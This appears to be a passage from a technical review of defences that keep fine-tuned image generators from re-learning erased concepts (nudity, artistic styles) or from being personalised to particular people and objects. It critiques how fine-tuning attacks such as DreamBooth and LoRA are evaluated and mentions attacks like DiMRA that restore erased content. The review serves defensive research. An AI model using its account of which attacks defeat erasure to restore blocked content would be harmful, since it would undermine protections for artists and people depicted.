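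One proposed alternative is a retrieval test. The tester collects about ten photographs of each of ten similar-looking subjects, such as ten zebras, and ranks all the photographs by their similarity to the generated picture, using networks trained to tell individual animals apart. If the picture shows the right zebra, that zebra's photographs should rank highest. The average precision was 79% with real photographs as queries and about 35% with generated pictures. A picture copied directly from the reference photographs would score almost perfectly, so testers also need to check whether the model follows the prompt.

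Such a test would not have to replace SGR, but it would settle a case that SGR handles badly. Suppose an attacker trains both models on photographs of one beagle. If the unprotected control then draws that beagle and the immunised model draws an ordinary one, the defence has worked, but the CLIP gap will be small because both pictures show a beagle. The gap will also be small if both models draw an ordinary beagle, but in that case the attack has failed and the defence has not been tested.

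## Experiments on re-learning an erased concept

In a controlled re-learning trial, researchers erase a concept from an image generator, immunise one copy of the erased model and keep another as the control. They then train both on the same pictures of the concept and compare the results. IMMA's test on ten objects followed this plan and gave a clear result, but its trials on artistic styles and nudity are harder to interpret.

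### Artistic styles

Zheng and Yeh used ESD to erase the styles of eight artists from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one artist per model. For each artist, they generated 20 pictures for the immunisation and 20 different ones for the attack. The attack was LoRA for 20 epochs. They then prompted both models with "An artwork by" and the artist's name, and calculated the similarity gap ratio (SGR), in percent:

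| Style | LPIPS | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 17.6 | 4.8 | 18.4 |
| Pablo Picasso | 28.1 | 4.6 | 21.8 |
| Tyler Edlin | 28.7 | 5.9 | 26.1 |
| Kelly McKernan | 23.3 | 9.3 | 15.0 |
| Kilian Eng | 26.8 | 4.6 | 25.7 |
| Claude Monet | 31.1 | 7.3 | 31.5 |
| Thomas Kinkade | 18.5 | 9.4 | 39.6 |
| Kirbi Fagan | 16.2 | 1.2 | 15.1 |
| Average | 23.8 | 5.9 | 24.1 |

(The averages are calculated from the eight values. The running text of the paper gives 21.84%, 5.5% and 23.35%.)

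All 24 gaps are positive, and they stayed about the same size throughout the 20 epochs, so the immunised models were not catching up in that time. By CLIP and DINO, the gaps are only a little over half as large as those for objects. IMMA may still protect styles as well as objects, because a model with Monet erased will probably still generate some painting for "An artwork by Claude Monet", and that painting will already look a little like the references. The starting score would then be higher than for objects, and even a perfect defence would get a lower SGR.

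The three measures also rank the artists differently by how well IMMA protected them. McKernan has the smallest gap by DINO and the second largest by CLIP. The averages are therefore more trustworthy than the result for any one artist. Zheng and Yeh did not use a classifier for styles, so the only check on these scores is the user study, in which all 30 participants preferred the control's pictures.

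The attack also favoured the defender because the immunisation pictures and the attack pictures came from the same generator and the same kind of prompt. They were probably much more alike than a defender's collection and a real attacker's scans of paintings would be. The test prompt was also nearly the same as the prompt used to make the training pictures, so a model could do well by reproducing them, without being able to make anything new in the artist's style.

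### Nudity

For nudity, Zheng and Yeh started from the 351 images generated by the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 in which their detector had found exposed body parts. They used 50 of these images, with their prompts, for immunisation and another 50 for the LoRA attack on a model from which ESD had erased nudity. They tested with the remaining 251 prompts.

After the attack, the control model's images had 40% as many detections as the original model's, and the immunised model's had 20% as many, so immunisation halved the number of detections.

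The attack was not very strong, since it restored the control to only 40% of the original model's nudity level, and some of that may have remained after ESD. Zheng and Yeh do not report the level before the attack, so it is uncertain how much the immunised model recovered relative to the control. If ESD had removed all nudity, the immunised model recovered half as much as the control. If ESD had left 10% of the original level, it recovered a third as much, (20 − 10)/(40 − 10). Either way, this is weaker evidence than the object trial, where the attack clearly worked on most of the control models.

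### Several concepts at once

Zheng and Yeh demonstrated that a model immunised with IMMA against Van Gogh's style resisted re-learning that style but not Monet's or Picasso's. To protect many artists, a developer needs a single set of weights that resists re-learning all of their styles, which MIMA is designed to provide.

What distinguishes MIMA from IMMA is the way it merges the copies that it has trained on the separate concepts, one step each per round. For most weights, it simply takes the average of the copies. For the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers, it solves

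$$\min_W\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad Wc_n=W_nc_n\ \text{for every target concept } n$$

where $W_n$ is the matrix from the copy trained on concept $n$, and $P$ is a set of harmless concepts. The merged matrix must treat each target concept exactly as that concept's own copy does, while changing as little as possible for the harmless ones. The problem has an exact solution, so MIMA can calculate how a small change to the original weights would affect the merged model, and use this to raise the merged model's loss.

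Zheng and Yeh compared MIMA with two extensions of IMMA. The first, joint training, pools the images of all the concepts and runs IMMA on them with DreamBooth as the simulated attack. The second, which they call Compose, merges the key and value matrices as MIMA does but keeps all other weights frozen.

They used UCE to erase five sets of two artistic styles and five sets of three, then attacked each model with LoRA on all of its erased styles together. The table gives the gap (MSGR, in percent) at step 400 of the attack, averaged from the results for the individual sets.

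| Defence | Two styles: CLIP | Two styles: DINO | Two styles: LPIPS | Three styles: CLIP | Three styles: DINO | Three styles: LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 1.8 | 9.9 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 12.9 | 2.8 |
| Merging baseline | 4.4 | 15.5 | 10.3 | 6.1 | 26.5 | 17.7 |
| MIMA | 7.4 | 27.5 | 23.3 | 10.8 | 40.6 | 36.8 |

MIMA did better than joint training on every set and measure, and did worse than the merging baseline in only three of 30 comparisons. The paper reports average improvements of 18.95% over joint training and 10.94% over the merging baseline. These are percentage-point differences averaged over three measures with very different scales, so the separate figures are more informative.

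Three of the baselines' results are negative, meaning that the immunised model ended up closer to the references than the control did. Joint training scored −1.3% by CLIP and −1.2% by LPIPS on the set of Kinkade, Monet and Fagan, and the merging baseline scored −5.3% by DINO on McKernan and Van Gogh. Immunisation may have made re-learning easier in these cases, but chance is at least as likely. Zheng and Yeh ran each experiment once, with one random seed, so we can't tell how much a gap would vary between runs. MIMA's lead is too consistent to be an accident, but a difference of a few points on one set is weak evidence.

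Oddly, three styles seem easier to protect than two. The trend is reversed for objects, where MIMA's average DINO gap was 48% for sets of two and 34% for sets of three. The sets contain different concepts, so the number of concepts may have little to do with these differences.

Joint training also looks better in the object trials than its similarity scores suggest. On three sets of three objects, average accuracy after the attack was 15.6% with joint training and 17.6% with the merging baseline, compared with 39.0% on the controls. Joint training thus prevented more than half of the re-learning and did slightly better than merging, although its average DINO gap on sets of three objects was only 5%, compared with 12% for merging. But neither baseline was reliable. With both, accuracy stayed below 1% on one set but rose above 20% on the other two.

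### Copying is not the same as re-learning

IMMA and MIMA both raise the loss that remains after a simulated attack. *GIFT* does not simulate an attack at all. It alternates between training the whole image network on safe pictures, with the ordinary diffusion loss, and changing the cross-attention layers to lower an immunisation loss:

$$L_{\text{immunise}}=-L(\mathbf{x}_m,\mathbf{c}_m;\theta)+\beta\sum_j\lVert z^{(j)}-\epsilon^{(j)}\rVert_2^2$$

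Here $\mathbf{x}_m$ and $\mathbf{c}_m$ are pictures and captions of the target concept, and $z^{(j)}$ is the output of layer $j$ when the network processes them. The first term raises the diffusion loss on the target. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, pushes each layer's output towards random noise $\epsilon^{(j)}$ with the same mean and variance.

The noise term is meant to remove information about the concept that remains in the intermediate layers. The paper justifies it with the information-theoretic result that a network's final output cannot contain more information about the input than its intermediate layers do, so removing information from those layers also limits the output. This argument applies to information the model retains and does not guarantee anything about what the model can learn again from the attacker's pictures.

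Training on safe pictures is meant to limit the damage to other concepts. Each immunisation step starts from weights just adjusted on those pictures, and the *GIFT* paper argues that this steers immunisation away from changes that would undo the adjustment. The mathematical term behind this argument appears whenever two kinds of training step alternate, so experiments are needed to measure how much it helps.

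The style trial tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ten artists. As in the IMMA trial, it used 20 generated pictures per artist for immunisation and 20 others for the attack. The important difference is the test prompt. The pictures came from prompts for a painting in the artist's style, but the test asked for a painting of a cat in that style. To pass, a model must have learned the style well enough to apply it to a new subject.

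With Van Gogh, the ESD model could generate cats in the artist's style by step 100 of the attack. It then began to overfit, and its pictures became more like the training pictures and followed the prompt less well. The IMMA model produced pure noise throughout. The *GIFT* model produced noise until about step 600, then started to reproduce its training pictures. These results had Van Gogh's style but did not include the cat. The other artists showed the same general pattern.

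The scores seem to contradict each other because LPIPS and DINO measure similarity to the references, while the CLIP score in this trial measures agreement with the prompt. A copied landscape raises similarity to the references, but its CLIP score stays low because a landscape is a poor match for "a painting of a cat", even if it looks like a Van Gogh.

An attacker who wants new works in an artist's style already has the originals and has little use for copies, so agreement with the prompt matters more than similarity to the originals. But prompt agreement isn't enough, because a photograph of a cat would match most of a prompt for a cat in the artist's style. The attack succeeds only if the pictures show both the requested subject and the style, so a tester needs both kinds of score, ideally for the same pictures.

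Copying is weaker evidence for the defence than it may seem, because the ESD model also drifted towards its training pictures when the attack went on too long. Unlike the *GIFT* model, though, the ESD model first produced good new pictures. A real attacker would save the model at intervals and keep the best version, so a tester should compare the best result from each model rather than the last one. Twenty pictures are also easy to memorise, and a larger, more varied collection might have taught the *GIFT* model the style.

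The test on explicit content used 40 pictures from a public dataset, split between immunisation and attack, and compared results after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps. The ESD model quickly regained the ability to produce explicit pictures, while the *GIFT* model produced noisy or failed images. IMMA also blocked the content but made it harder to teach the model anything else. The evidence is a set of example pictures. The paper lists a nudity detector among its measures but gives no table of detections for this test, so the size of the effect is unknown.

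Two results of the explicit-content trial are puzzling. First, a model treated with both ESD and IMMA failed to block explicit content and also learned safe concepts badly, whereas Zheng and Yeh found that the same combination halved the number of detections. Different training pictures or settings could explain this, but example images aren't enough to tell. Second, 1,000 further steps of training on a harmless prompt about a barn and mountains made the *GIFT* model more resistant, which the paper doesn't explain. This test would be worth repeating, since harmless training often brings erased concepts back.

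### Erasure designed to survive fine-tuning

Some researchers build resistance to re-learning into the erasure itself. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, observe that an erased model keeps harmless concepts related to the erased one, which makes re-learning easier. For example, a model with nudity erased can still depict skin. Their method is designed to make these related concepts break down if someone trains the model on the erased concept.

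Like IMMA, it simulates a short attack and changes the weights according to the outcome. For a small simulated step of size $\tau$, the quantity that it minimises is approximately

$$-L_f+\tau\lVert\nabla L_f\rVert_2^2+\tau\zeta\,\nabla L_f\cdot\nabla L_r$$

where $L_f$ is the loss on the erased concept, $L_r$ the loss on harmless concepts, and $\zeta$ a weighting. The first term keeps the loss on the erased concept high. The second makes its gradient small, which slows the attack down. The third makes the two gradients point in opposing directions, so that any step that teaches the model the erased concept makes it worse at the harmless ones.

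Gao and colleagues added this to six versions of erasure on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and attacked each version with and without it. The table shows the percentage of test pictures that a detector marked as nude when the attack used pictures from several prompts. The original model scored 97.2%. The recovered share is calculated here from each model's own score before the attack. SDD trains the model to treat the concept's name like an empty prompt, and RECE repeats the UCE edit to close loopholes left by the previous round.

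| Erasure method | Control: before attack | Control: 50 steps | Control: 300 steps | Protected: before attack | Protected: 50 steps | Protected: 300 steps | Recovered share: 50 steps | Recovered share: 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u, weak | 6.3 | 19.0 | 34.5 | 0.0 | 8.5 | 26.1 | 67 | 93 |
| ESD-u, strong | 3.5 | 26.8 | 33.8 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 26.8 | 15 | 88 |
| ESD, all layers | 6.3 | 32.4 | 55.6 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 33.1 | 8 | 67 |
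| SDD | 1.4 | 33.1 | 54.2 | 0.0 | 20.4 | 48.6 | 64 | 92 |
| UCE | 16.9 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 1.4 | 24.7 | 25.4 | 118 | 121 |
| RECE | 4.9 | 16.2 | 22.5 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 13.4 | 25 | 52 |

The protected models ended below their controls in all six cases, so the method helps, but much of the resistance is short-lived. With ESD applied to all layers, the protected model had recovered 8% as much as the control after 50 steps and 67% as much after 300, so a test that stopped at 50 steps would have made this defence look much stronger than it is.

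For UCE, the protected model gained more from the attack than the control did, but it still ended lower because it started at 1.4% instead of 16.9%. The extra training seems to have completed a partial erasure rather than made re-learning harder. The scores are consistent with a test of 142 pictures, in which one picture changes the score by 0.7 points, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

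The planned breakdown of related concepts may not last either. Gao and colleagues examined the pictures one protected model produced for the word "woman" during the first 12 steps of an attack. After one step, the picture had no human features. Over the next steps, the model got better at drawing women again, although the quality remained low.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, present a method called ResAlign, which penalises any increase in harmfulness after simulated fine-tuning. Instead of following the training step by step, ResAlign treats the fine-tuned weights as the solution to

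$$\theta_{\text{FT}}=\arg\min_{\theta'}\;L_{\text{FT}}(\theta')+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert_2^2$$

The first term is the fine-tuner's training loss, and the second keeps the new weights $\theta'$ close to the released weights $\theta$, as a short training run would. A larger $\gamma$ allows $\theta'$ to move further from $\theta$. This formulation makes it possible to estimate how the released weights affect the fine-tuned ones without storing every intermediate step.

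ResAlign also varies the data, optimiser, learning rate and number of steps in its simulated training, and uses both full fine-tuning and LoRA. This variety mattered more than the better estimate. After fine-tuning on harmless pictures, the model produced sexual content for 22.7% of prompts without any of these components and for 18.3% with the better estimate alone. Also varying the data reduced this to 3.2%, and varying the training settings as well reduced it to 1.9%. IMMA uses one fixed attack during immunisation, so it may lack the more useful component.

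Most of the ResAlign tests use harmless pictures, but in one that is closer to a re-learning attack, Li and colleagues mixed explicit pictures into the training data in different proportions. When explicit pictures made up 20% or more of the data, most of the other erased models produced nearly as much sexual content as the original Stable Diffusion. ResAlign produced much less than those models at every proportion, though its output of sexual content also rose. The paper also reports that ResAlign beat IMMA and meta-unlearning, but that comparison used harmless pictures, so it does not show which of the three best resists a deliberate attacker.

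Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, propose that tests of erasure should always measure whether it persists under later fine-tuning, as well as how well it removes the target and preserves everything else. They found that some attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) barely change during fine-tuning. In erased models, these heads also end up closer to their original state after fine-tuning than other heads. Their method, SHACE, therefore leaves these heads unchanged and erases the concept elsewhere in the network. They report better resistance to recovery, but their threat model is fine-tuning unrelated to the erased concept. They also criticise ResAlign for depending on the kinds of training it simulates, although SHACE itself selects the stable heads based on how they behave under DreamBooth, LoRA and Custom Diffusion.

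### How much a failed attack proves

When the control and the immunised model differ only in the immunisation, and the attack works on the control, a gap between them is good evidence that immunisation slowed this attack. The *GIFT* style trial is less well controlled because it compares a model immunised with *GIFT* to one erased with ESD, so the gap reflects the different methods of removing the style as well as the immunisation.

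A well-matched trial uses the same attack settings on models with and without immunisation. This is a sensible way to measure the effect of immunisation, but a real attacker has only the immunised model and would adjust the attack until it worked. Tuning favoured the defence in the MIMA trials. Zheng and Yeh chose its training length from ten candidates and describe no similar search for the attack.

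Attacks designed to restore erased concepts can work better than standard fine-tuning. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) presents DiMRA, an attack that reversed leading erasure methods based on fine-tuning, and a new defence that resisted it better. Almost all the figures above come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, and *Concept Score Relearning* (2026) warns that re-learning strategies developed for one family of models may not transfer to another. If an attack built for Stable Diffusion fails on a newer model such as FLUX, the attack may be unsuited to that model.

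Li and colleagues, who developed ResAlign, doubt that perfect resistance to harmful data is possible, because an attacker can teach the model the erased concept as if it were new, and pre-trained image generators are very good at learning from a few examples. A thorough re-learning test would therefore also let the attacker teach the concept under an invented word, as in a personalisation attack.

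## Experiments on personalising a model to a new concept

Personalisation is harder to score than re-learning. An attacker who personalises a model to a castle needs the model to draw the exact castle in the photographs, but a model that has never seen that castle can still draw castles, and some will look a bit like it.

### A scale for the right subject

Ruiz and colleagues published figures that give a rough scale for DINO scores. Real photographs of the same subject score 0.774, which is a sensible ceiling. They also used personalised models to generate random members of the subject's category (any dog, say, rather than the dog in the photographs) and compared the results with photographs of the subject. These images scored 0.493 on average, so a picture of a different dog gets nearly two thirds of the score of a real photograph of the right one.

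On a scale where 0.493 is 0% and 0.774 is 100%, DreamBooth's average of 0.668 on Stable Diffusion is at 62% and Textual Inversion's 0.569 is at 27%. The scale is approximate because the 0.493 comes from Imagen, a Google image generator, and training on the subject may have made the random dogs look more like that subject.

The scale also suggests how large a gap to expect from a defence. Suppose that an attacked immunised model draws a perfectly good picture of the wrong dog. The similarity gap ratio (SGR) would then be about

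$$\frac{0.668-0.493}{0.668}\approx 26\%\ \text{for DreamBooth},\qquad \frac{0.569-0.493}{0.569}\approx 13\%\ \text{for Textual Inversion}$$

A much larger gap means the pictures no longer show any dog well, while a smaller one means the attacker reproduced part of the likeness.

A tester could score the model on each subject before any fine-tuning and use that starting score instead of this borrowed scale. *DisenBooth* (2023), which presents a personalisation method, includes untuned Stable Diffusion in its comparisons for reference. The result tables for IMMA and MIMA give only the gaps.

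### IMMA on ten subjects

Zheng and Yeh took ten subjects from a public collection, with four to six real photographs of each. They immunised Stable Diffusion against one subject and one attack method at a time, ran that attack on the immunised model and the control, and prompted both models to generate the subject on a beach.

The subject had one placeholder word during immunisation and a different one during the attack. This matters because IMMA changes the cross-attention layers, which process the prompt word by word, so immunisation could just train the model to spoil the picture whenever one particular word appears. UCE shows that such an edit is possible. The defence would then look perfect in a test that reused the same word, but fail if the attacker chose another.

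The photographs were probably a less demanding test, because the defender may well have had the exact pictures that the attacker used. Zheng and Yeh do not describe splitting the pictures between defence and attack, and there were only four to six to split.

The table shows the SGR in percent, measured with DINO except in the last row.

| Subject | Textual Inversion | DreamBooth | DreamBooth LoRA |
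|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 53.5 | 12.6 | 43.2 |
| Car | 37.1 | 27.0 | 34.4 |
| Chair | 40.2 | −14.7 | 8.9 |
| Glasses | 28.5 | 13.4 | 37.6 |
| Instrument | 48.9 | 24.6 | 40.4 |
| Wooden pot | 7.0 | 29.3 | 32.7 |
| Lighthouse | 36.3 | −7.4 | 48.4 |
| Motorbike | 48.4 | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| Houseplant | 41.2 | 9.2 | 24.9 |
| Purse | 24.4 | 25.0 | 0.5 |
| Average | 36.6 | 12.0 | 27.7 |
| Average (CLIP) | 9.1 | 2.3 | 6.6 |

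IMMA did best against Textual Inversion, which trains a single word vector, and worst against DreamBooth, which can train the whole network. This is roughly as expected, because IMMA alters only the cross-attention layers, and an attack that can also change other layers has more ways to get around it.

Protection varied a lot around the averages. The motorbike was well protected against Textual Inversion but hardly at all against DreamBooth, while the purse was protected against both but not against DreamBooth LoRA. The table has one subject per row and no repeated runs, so it's hard to tell how much of this variation is chance.

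### The chair and the lighthouse

DreamBooth failed to learn the chair and the lighthouse on the control models as well as the immunised ones, so its negative gaps for these two concepts do not mean that immunisation helped the attacker. If neither model generates the right lighthouse, one model's output will still look more like it by chance.

DreamBooth may have failed on an unprotected model partly because Zheng and Yeh used the same settings for every subject, and subjects differ in how easily a model learns them. Ruiz and colleagues could reproduce a corgi from two photographs but needed at least three for an unusual backpack. The prompt may also have contributed. As printed, it contains only the placeholder, without an ordinary noun such as "chair". When Ruiz and colleagues trained Imagen without the noun, the DINO score fell from 0.744 to 0.303. If Zheng and Yeh also left it out of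 the attack, they seriously weakened DreamBooth.

The other two attacks produced positive gaps for both subjects, including 48.4% for the lighthouse with DreamBooth LoRA, so IMMA seems to have had some effect on them. A fair test with DreamBooth would first tune the attack until the control generated the right chair, then try it on the immunised model.

Leaving out the two failed attacks raises the average DreamBooth gap from 12% to 18%, still the lowest of the three. On the scale above, an 18% gap would take DreamBooth from 0.668 down to about 0.55. That is about a third of the way from a generic subject to what the control achieved, and only slightly below the 0.569 that Textual Inversion reached on an unprotected model. This estimate is rough because it uses scores from other subjects, but a drop of this size should be easy to see. When Ruiz and colleagues showed people pictures from two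 methods whose DINO scores differed by about 0.1, they judged the higher-scoring method more faithful to the subject in 68% of comparisons and the other in 22%. IMMA probably made DreamBooth's likenesses clearly worse but did not prevent them.

### Learning other subjects

To check whether an innocent user could still personalise the immunised model, Zheng and Yeh ran the same attacks with the nine non-target subjects. They report the relative similarity gap ratio (RSGR), which is positive if immunisation changed the pictures of the target more than those of the other subjects. With similarity measured by DINO, the RSGR averaged 47% for Textual Inversion, 28% for DreamBooth and 35% for DreamBooth LoRA, and it was positive for every subject and attack.

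IMMA's effect is therefore at least partly specific to the target. But a positive RSGR is weak evidence on its own. With DreamBooth, the lighthouse had an RSGR of 35%, better than average, although the attack had failed on the control and there was no successful learning to prevent. The two models generated different wrong lighthouses, and that difference produced the positive RSGR.

Zheng and Yeh also compared IMMA with the noise tool MIST. Both stopped Textual Inversion in the example pictures. Saving the treated photographs as JPEG files, which discards fine detail, removed MIST's protection. MIST also failed against DreamBooth. IMMA withstood the JPEG test, although the defender had included JPEG pictures in the immunisation.

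### MIMA and the attacker's choice of method

For MIMA, Zheng and Yeh used thirteen subjects from the same collection, including pets, furniture and scenes, and immunised each model against two or three of them together. They then attacked the same immunised weights with Textual Inversion, DreamBooth, DreamBooth LoRA and Custom Diffusion. This is more realistic than the IMMA trial, because a developer can release only one version of the weights and cannot choose how people will fine-tune it.

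The table shows the average gap, measured with DINO and given in percent, over five sets of two subjects and five sets of three. Each underlying figure is an average over the four attacks.

| Defence | Two subjects | Three subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 13.4 | 14.5 |
| Merging baseline | 10.2 | 11.0 |
| MIMA | 20.7 | 18.3 |

MIMA had the largest gap on nine of the ten sets. Its lead was much smaller than for artistic styles, and the two baselines swapped ranks, with joint training now ahead. Joint training simulates DreamBooth on the whole network, while the merging baseline changes only the key and value matrices, so joint training may protect better against attacks that change other layers.

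MIMA also did better on other subjects, with a multi-concept RSGR of 17% for sets of two and 15% for sets of three. This check is needed because immunisation can appear to protect the targets while changing the pictures of other subjects more. Joint training did this on the set of car, glasses and castle, with a modest gap of 10.3% on the targets but a multi-concept RSGR of −10.9%. However, the tuning favoured MIMA, since Zheng and Yeh chose its learning rate to balance the same two measures they report.

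All these scores come from step 40 of the attack, which is very early. Ruiz and colleagues found that DreamBooth needs about 1,000 steps for good results. In *Latent Diffusion Unlearning* (2025), a paper on protecting photographs, Textual Inversion trained for 1,500 steps on six pictures. At step 40, many of the control models may have learned only a little about their subjects, and a gap at that point shows at most that immunisation slowed the start of learning. (The MIMA paper uses "step" and "epoch" rather loosely. If 40 means passes over the photographs, the attack had at most about 240 updates per subject, which is still short.)

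Averaging over subjects at a single early step is also a poor choice. *DreamBlend* (2024), which presents another personalisation method, reports results for each subject separately because fine-tuning progresses differently for each one. At the same step, a model may have learned a particular cat but still be drawing a generic wooden pot.

Averaging over attacks can also hide one that still works. An average gap of 20% could combine a gap of 27% against three methods with none against the fourth, and an attacker who tried all four would find the one that works. The MIMA tables do not separate the four attacks, but the IMMA results show that gaps do differ between attacks. For the motorbike, the three gaps average 19%, even though DreamBooth worked almost as well on the immunised model as on the control.

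It would not be enough to report the smallest gap instead. Textual Inversion had a gap of only 7% on the wooden pot, but since it is a weak attack, its pictures might still be worse than DreamBooth's. What matters to the attacker is the best likeness that any method produces. A tester could therefore compare the best result on the immunised model with the best result on the control:

$$1-\frac{\max_a M(\mathbf x_r,\mathbf x_I^{a})}{\max_a M(\mathbf x_r,\mathbf x_A^{a})}$$

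where $a$ runs over the attacks and $M$ is the similarity to the reference photographs $\mathbf x_r$. Take the scores of 0.668 and 0.569 for DreamBooth and Textual Inversion, and reduce them by IMMA's average gaps of 18% and 36% for the eight subjects that DreamBooth could learn. The average gap is 27%, but the best-attack gap is 18%, because the attacker would simply use DreamBooth.

Zheng and Yeh's example pictures show what protecting a subject can look like more clearly than the scores do. After the model immunised with MIMA was trained with Custom Diffusion on photographs of a cat and a flower, it drew a black cat instead of the one in the photographs, and a flower of the wrong colour.

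### GIFT on 26 objects

The *GIFT* trial used DreamBooth on 26 objects from the same collection, each with more than eight photographs. It used some of each object's photographs for immunisation and the rest for the attack. This is a clear improvement on the IMMA trial, since a real defender would not have the attacker's pictures. For each object, the defence also trained on 500 generated pictures of ordinary members of its category, to preserve the model's general ability.

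Measured by CLIP, *GIFT* resisted the attack about as well as IMMA and did far less damage to the model's ability to learn harmless objects. In one example, both methods stopped the model from learning a plush tortoise, but only the model with *GIFT* could then learn a particular bass guitar properly. On this evidence, *GIFT* would be the better choice for a developer, because it gives up little resistance and keeps the model useful.

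However, the trial's two scores, CLIP and LPIPS, are not well suited to measuring likeness. As in the style trial, CLIP measures agreement with the prompt, so any plush tortoise on a beach will match a prompt for one. *BLIP-Diffusion* (2023) makes the same point about ordinary Stable Diffusion, which follows prompts well without knowing the subject. A low CLIP score therefore means that the attacked model no longer draws the requested scene properly. LPIPS penalises an image even if the tortoise has only changed position. The trial is good evidence that DreamBooth training goes wrong on a model with *GIFT*, but weak evidence about how much the model still learns of the specific tortoise's appearance.

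The harmless objects were also fairly easy cases, since a bass guitar has little in common with a plush tortoise. Another plush tortoise would be a harder test, and it matters because somebody may want pictures of their own child's toy.

### A newer defence and a larger gap

*Perturb a Model, Not an Image* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger effects with a defence called APDM. It trains on pairs of pictures, one showing the target and the other a generic member of the same category, and pushes the model towards the generic one. Like IMMA, it simulates the attack, but for longer. In each round, it runs 20 steps of personalisation on a copy of the model, works out after each step how the weights should change to counter the attack, and applies the sum of these changes to the original. Eight hundred rounds take about nine hours on one graphics card.

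The longer simulation made a large difference. For a person's face, the DINO score after a DreamBooth attack was 0.45 without any simulated attack, 0.34 with five steps per round, 0.21 with ten and 0.14 with twenty. The unprotected model scored 0.70. For a dog, the score fell from 0.61 to 0.10. In terms of SGR, these are gaps of 80% and 84%, compared with 12% for IMMA against DreamBooth. Different subjects and prompts make this comparison loose, and Lee and colleagues did not test IMMA themselves. (They describe APDM as the first defence of this kind to change the model's weights, although IMMA had done so two years earlier.)

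Scores of 0.10 and 0.14 are far below the roughly 0.49 expected for a good picture of the wrong subject, so APDM must be degrading the pictures rather than replacing the subject. BRISQUE, an image-quality measure on which higher is worse, also indicates lower quality, rising from 11 to 40 for the person and from 22 to 61 for the dog. Lee and colleagues count both low-quality pictures and pictures of a different subject as success, which is reasonable from the victim's point of view.

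The defence also held when the attacker had photographs the defender had not seen. With four to twelve such pictures of the person, the score stayed between 0.16 and 0.20. Noise-based protection is much more fragile in this respect. When Lee and colleagues treated all of the person's photographs with Anti-DreamBooth, a tool of the same type as MIST, DreamBooth scored 0.53. When they treated only one, it scored 0.70, the same as with no protection.

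For other subjects, they measured what RSGR leaves out by comparing the new pictures directly with the reference photographs. Models protected against a person or a dog could still learn a cat, a sneaker and a pair of glasses, with an average DINO score of 0.63 against 0.60 for the unprotected model. This is stronger evidence than IMMA's that protected models remain trainable, but the hard case was again left out. A model protected against one person might also have trouble learning another person, which tests on cats and sneakers cannot show.

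### Testing for a person's face

For faces, a face-recognition network provides a more direct test than DINO. It is trained to turn photographs of the same person into similar vectors, even when the hair, lighting and background differ. A tester could give the network generated pictures and measure how often it matches them to the right person in a collection of photographs, as in the retrieval test for individual zebras.

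*Hierarchical Anti-Aesthetics* (2026) protects photographs with faint noise, which is meant to make a model personalised on them produce worse images that look less like the person. Testers should measure image quality and resemblance separately, because a blurry fake can still be recognisable and humiliating, and a sharp image that looks like someone else does the victim little harm.

The immunisation trials relied on less direct evidence. For IMMA, Zheng and Yeh show example pictures in which DreamBooth LoRA could no longer reproduce particular people, but they give no recognition score. Lee and colleagues rely on DINO for both people and dogs. A better trial would report how many generated pictures contain a detectable face and how many of those faces a recogniser matches to the target. The control would first have to produce plenty of matches, to avoid repeating the problem with the chair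 and the lighthouse.

Even a defence that passed this test would block personalisation for authorised users too. *IDDM* (2026), a paper on privacy in personalised image generation, points out this drawback in noise-based tools. If a model were immunised against a woman's face, she would have as much trouble as an attacker fine-tuning it on her own face.

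## Comparing resistance to re-learning with resistance to personalisation

Researchers have tested IMMA and MIMA against both re-learning and personalisation attacks. The table lists the average similarity gap ratios (SGR) that Zheng and Yeh measured with DINO. A higher SGR means the immunised model fell further below the control.

| Defence | Attack | What the attacker taught the model | Average SGR (%) |
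|---|---|---|---|
| IMMA | Re-learning with LoRA | One artistic style | 24.1 |
| IMMA | Re-learning with LoRA | One category of object | 41.6 |
| IMMA | Personalisation with Textual Inversion | One subject | 36.6 |
| IMMA | Personalisation with DreamBooth | One subject | 12.0 |
| IMMA | Personalisation with DreamBooth LoRA | One subject | 27.7 |
| MIMA | Re-learning with LoRA | Two styles | 27.5 |
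| MIMA | Re-learning with LoRA | Three styles | 40.6 |
| MIMA | Re-learning with LoRA | Two categories of object | 48.1 |
| MIMA | Re-learning with LoRA | Three categories of object | 34.2 |
| MIMA | Personalisation, average of four methods | Two subjects | 20.7 |
| MIMA | Personalisation, average of four methods | Three subjects | 18.3 |

Personalisation looks harder to block than re-learning in MIMA's figures. IMMA's figures are mixed, since its gap for re-learning artistic styles is twice its gap for DreamBooth but only two thirds of its gap for Textual Inversion.

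### Why the averages are not comparable

The two kinds of trial have little in common except the measure:

| | Re-learning | Personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Stable Diffusion after erasure with ESD (IMMA) or UCE (MIMA) | Stable Diffusion with nothing erased |
| Target | An artist's style or a category of object | One particular object, pet or scene |
| Attacker's pictures | 20 generated pictures per concept | Four to six photographs per subject |
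| Adaptation method | LoRA | Textual Inversion, DreamBooth or DreamBooth LoRA, plus Custom Diffusion for MIMA |
| Word in the test prompt | The concept's own name | An invented word |
| Point of measurement for MIMA | Step 400 | Step 40 |

Any of these differences could change the average. Changing the adaptation method alone moves IMMA's personalisation gap from 12% to 37%. The source of the pictures probably matters too. The re-learning attacker trained on pictures generated by the original Stable Diffusion, and an edited copy of that model should fit them more easily than real photographs. Zheng and Yeh also measured MIMA's re-learning gap after ten times as many attack steps as its personalisation gap.

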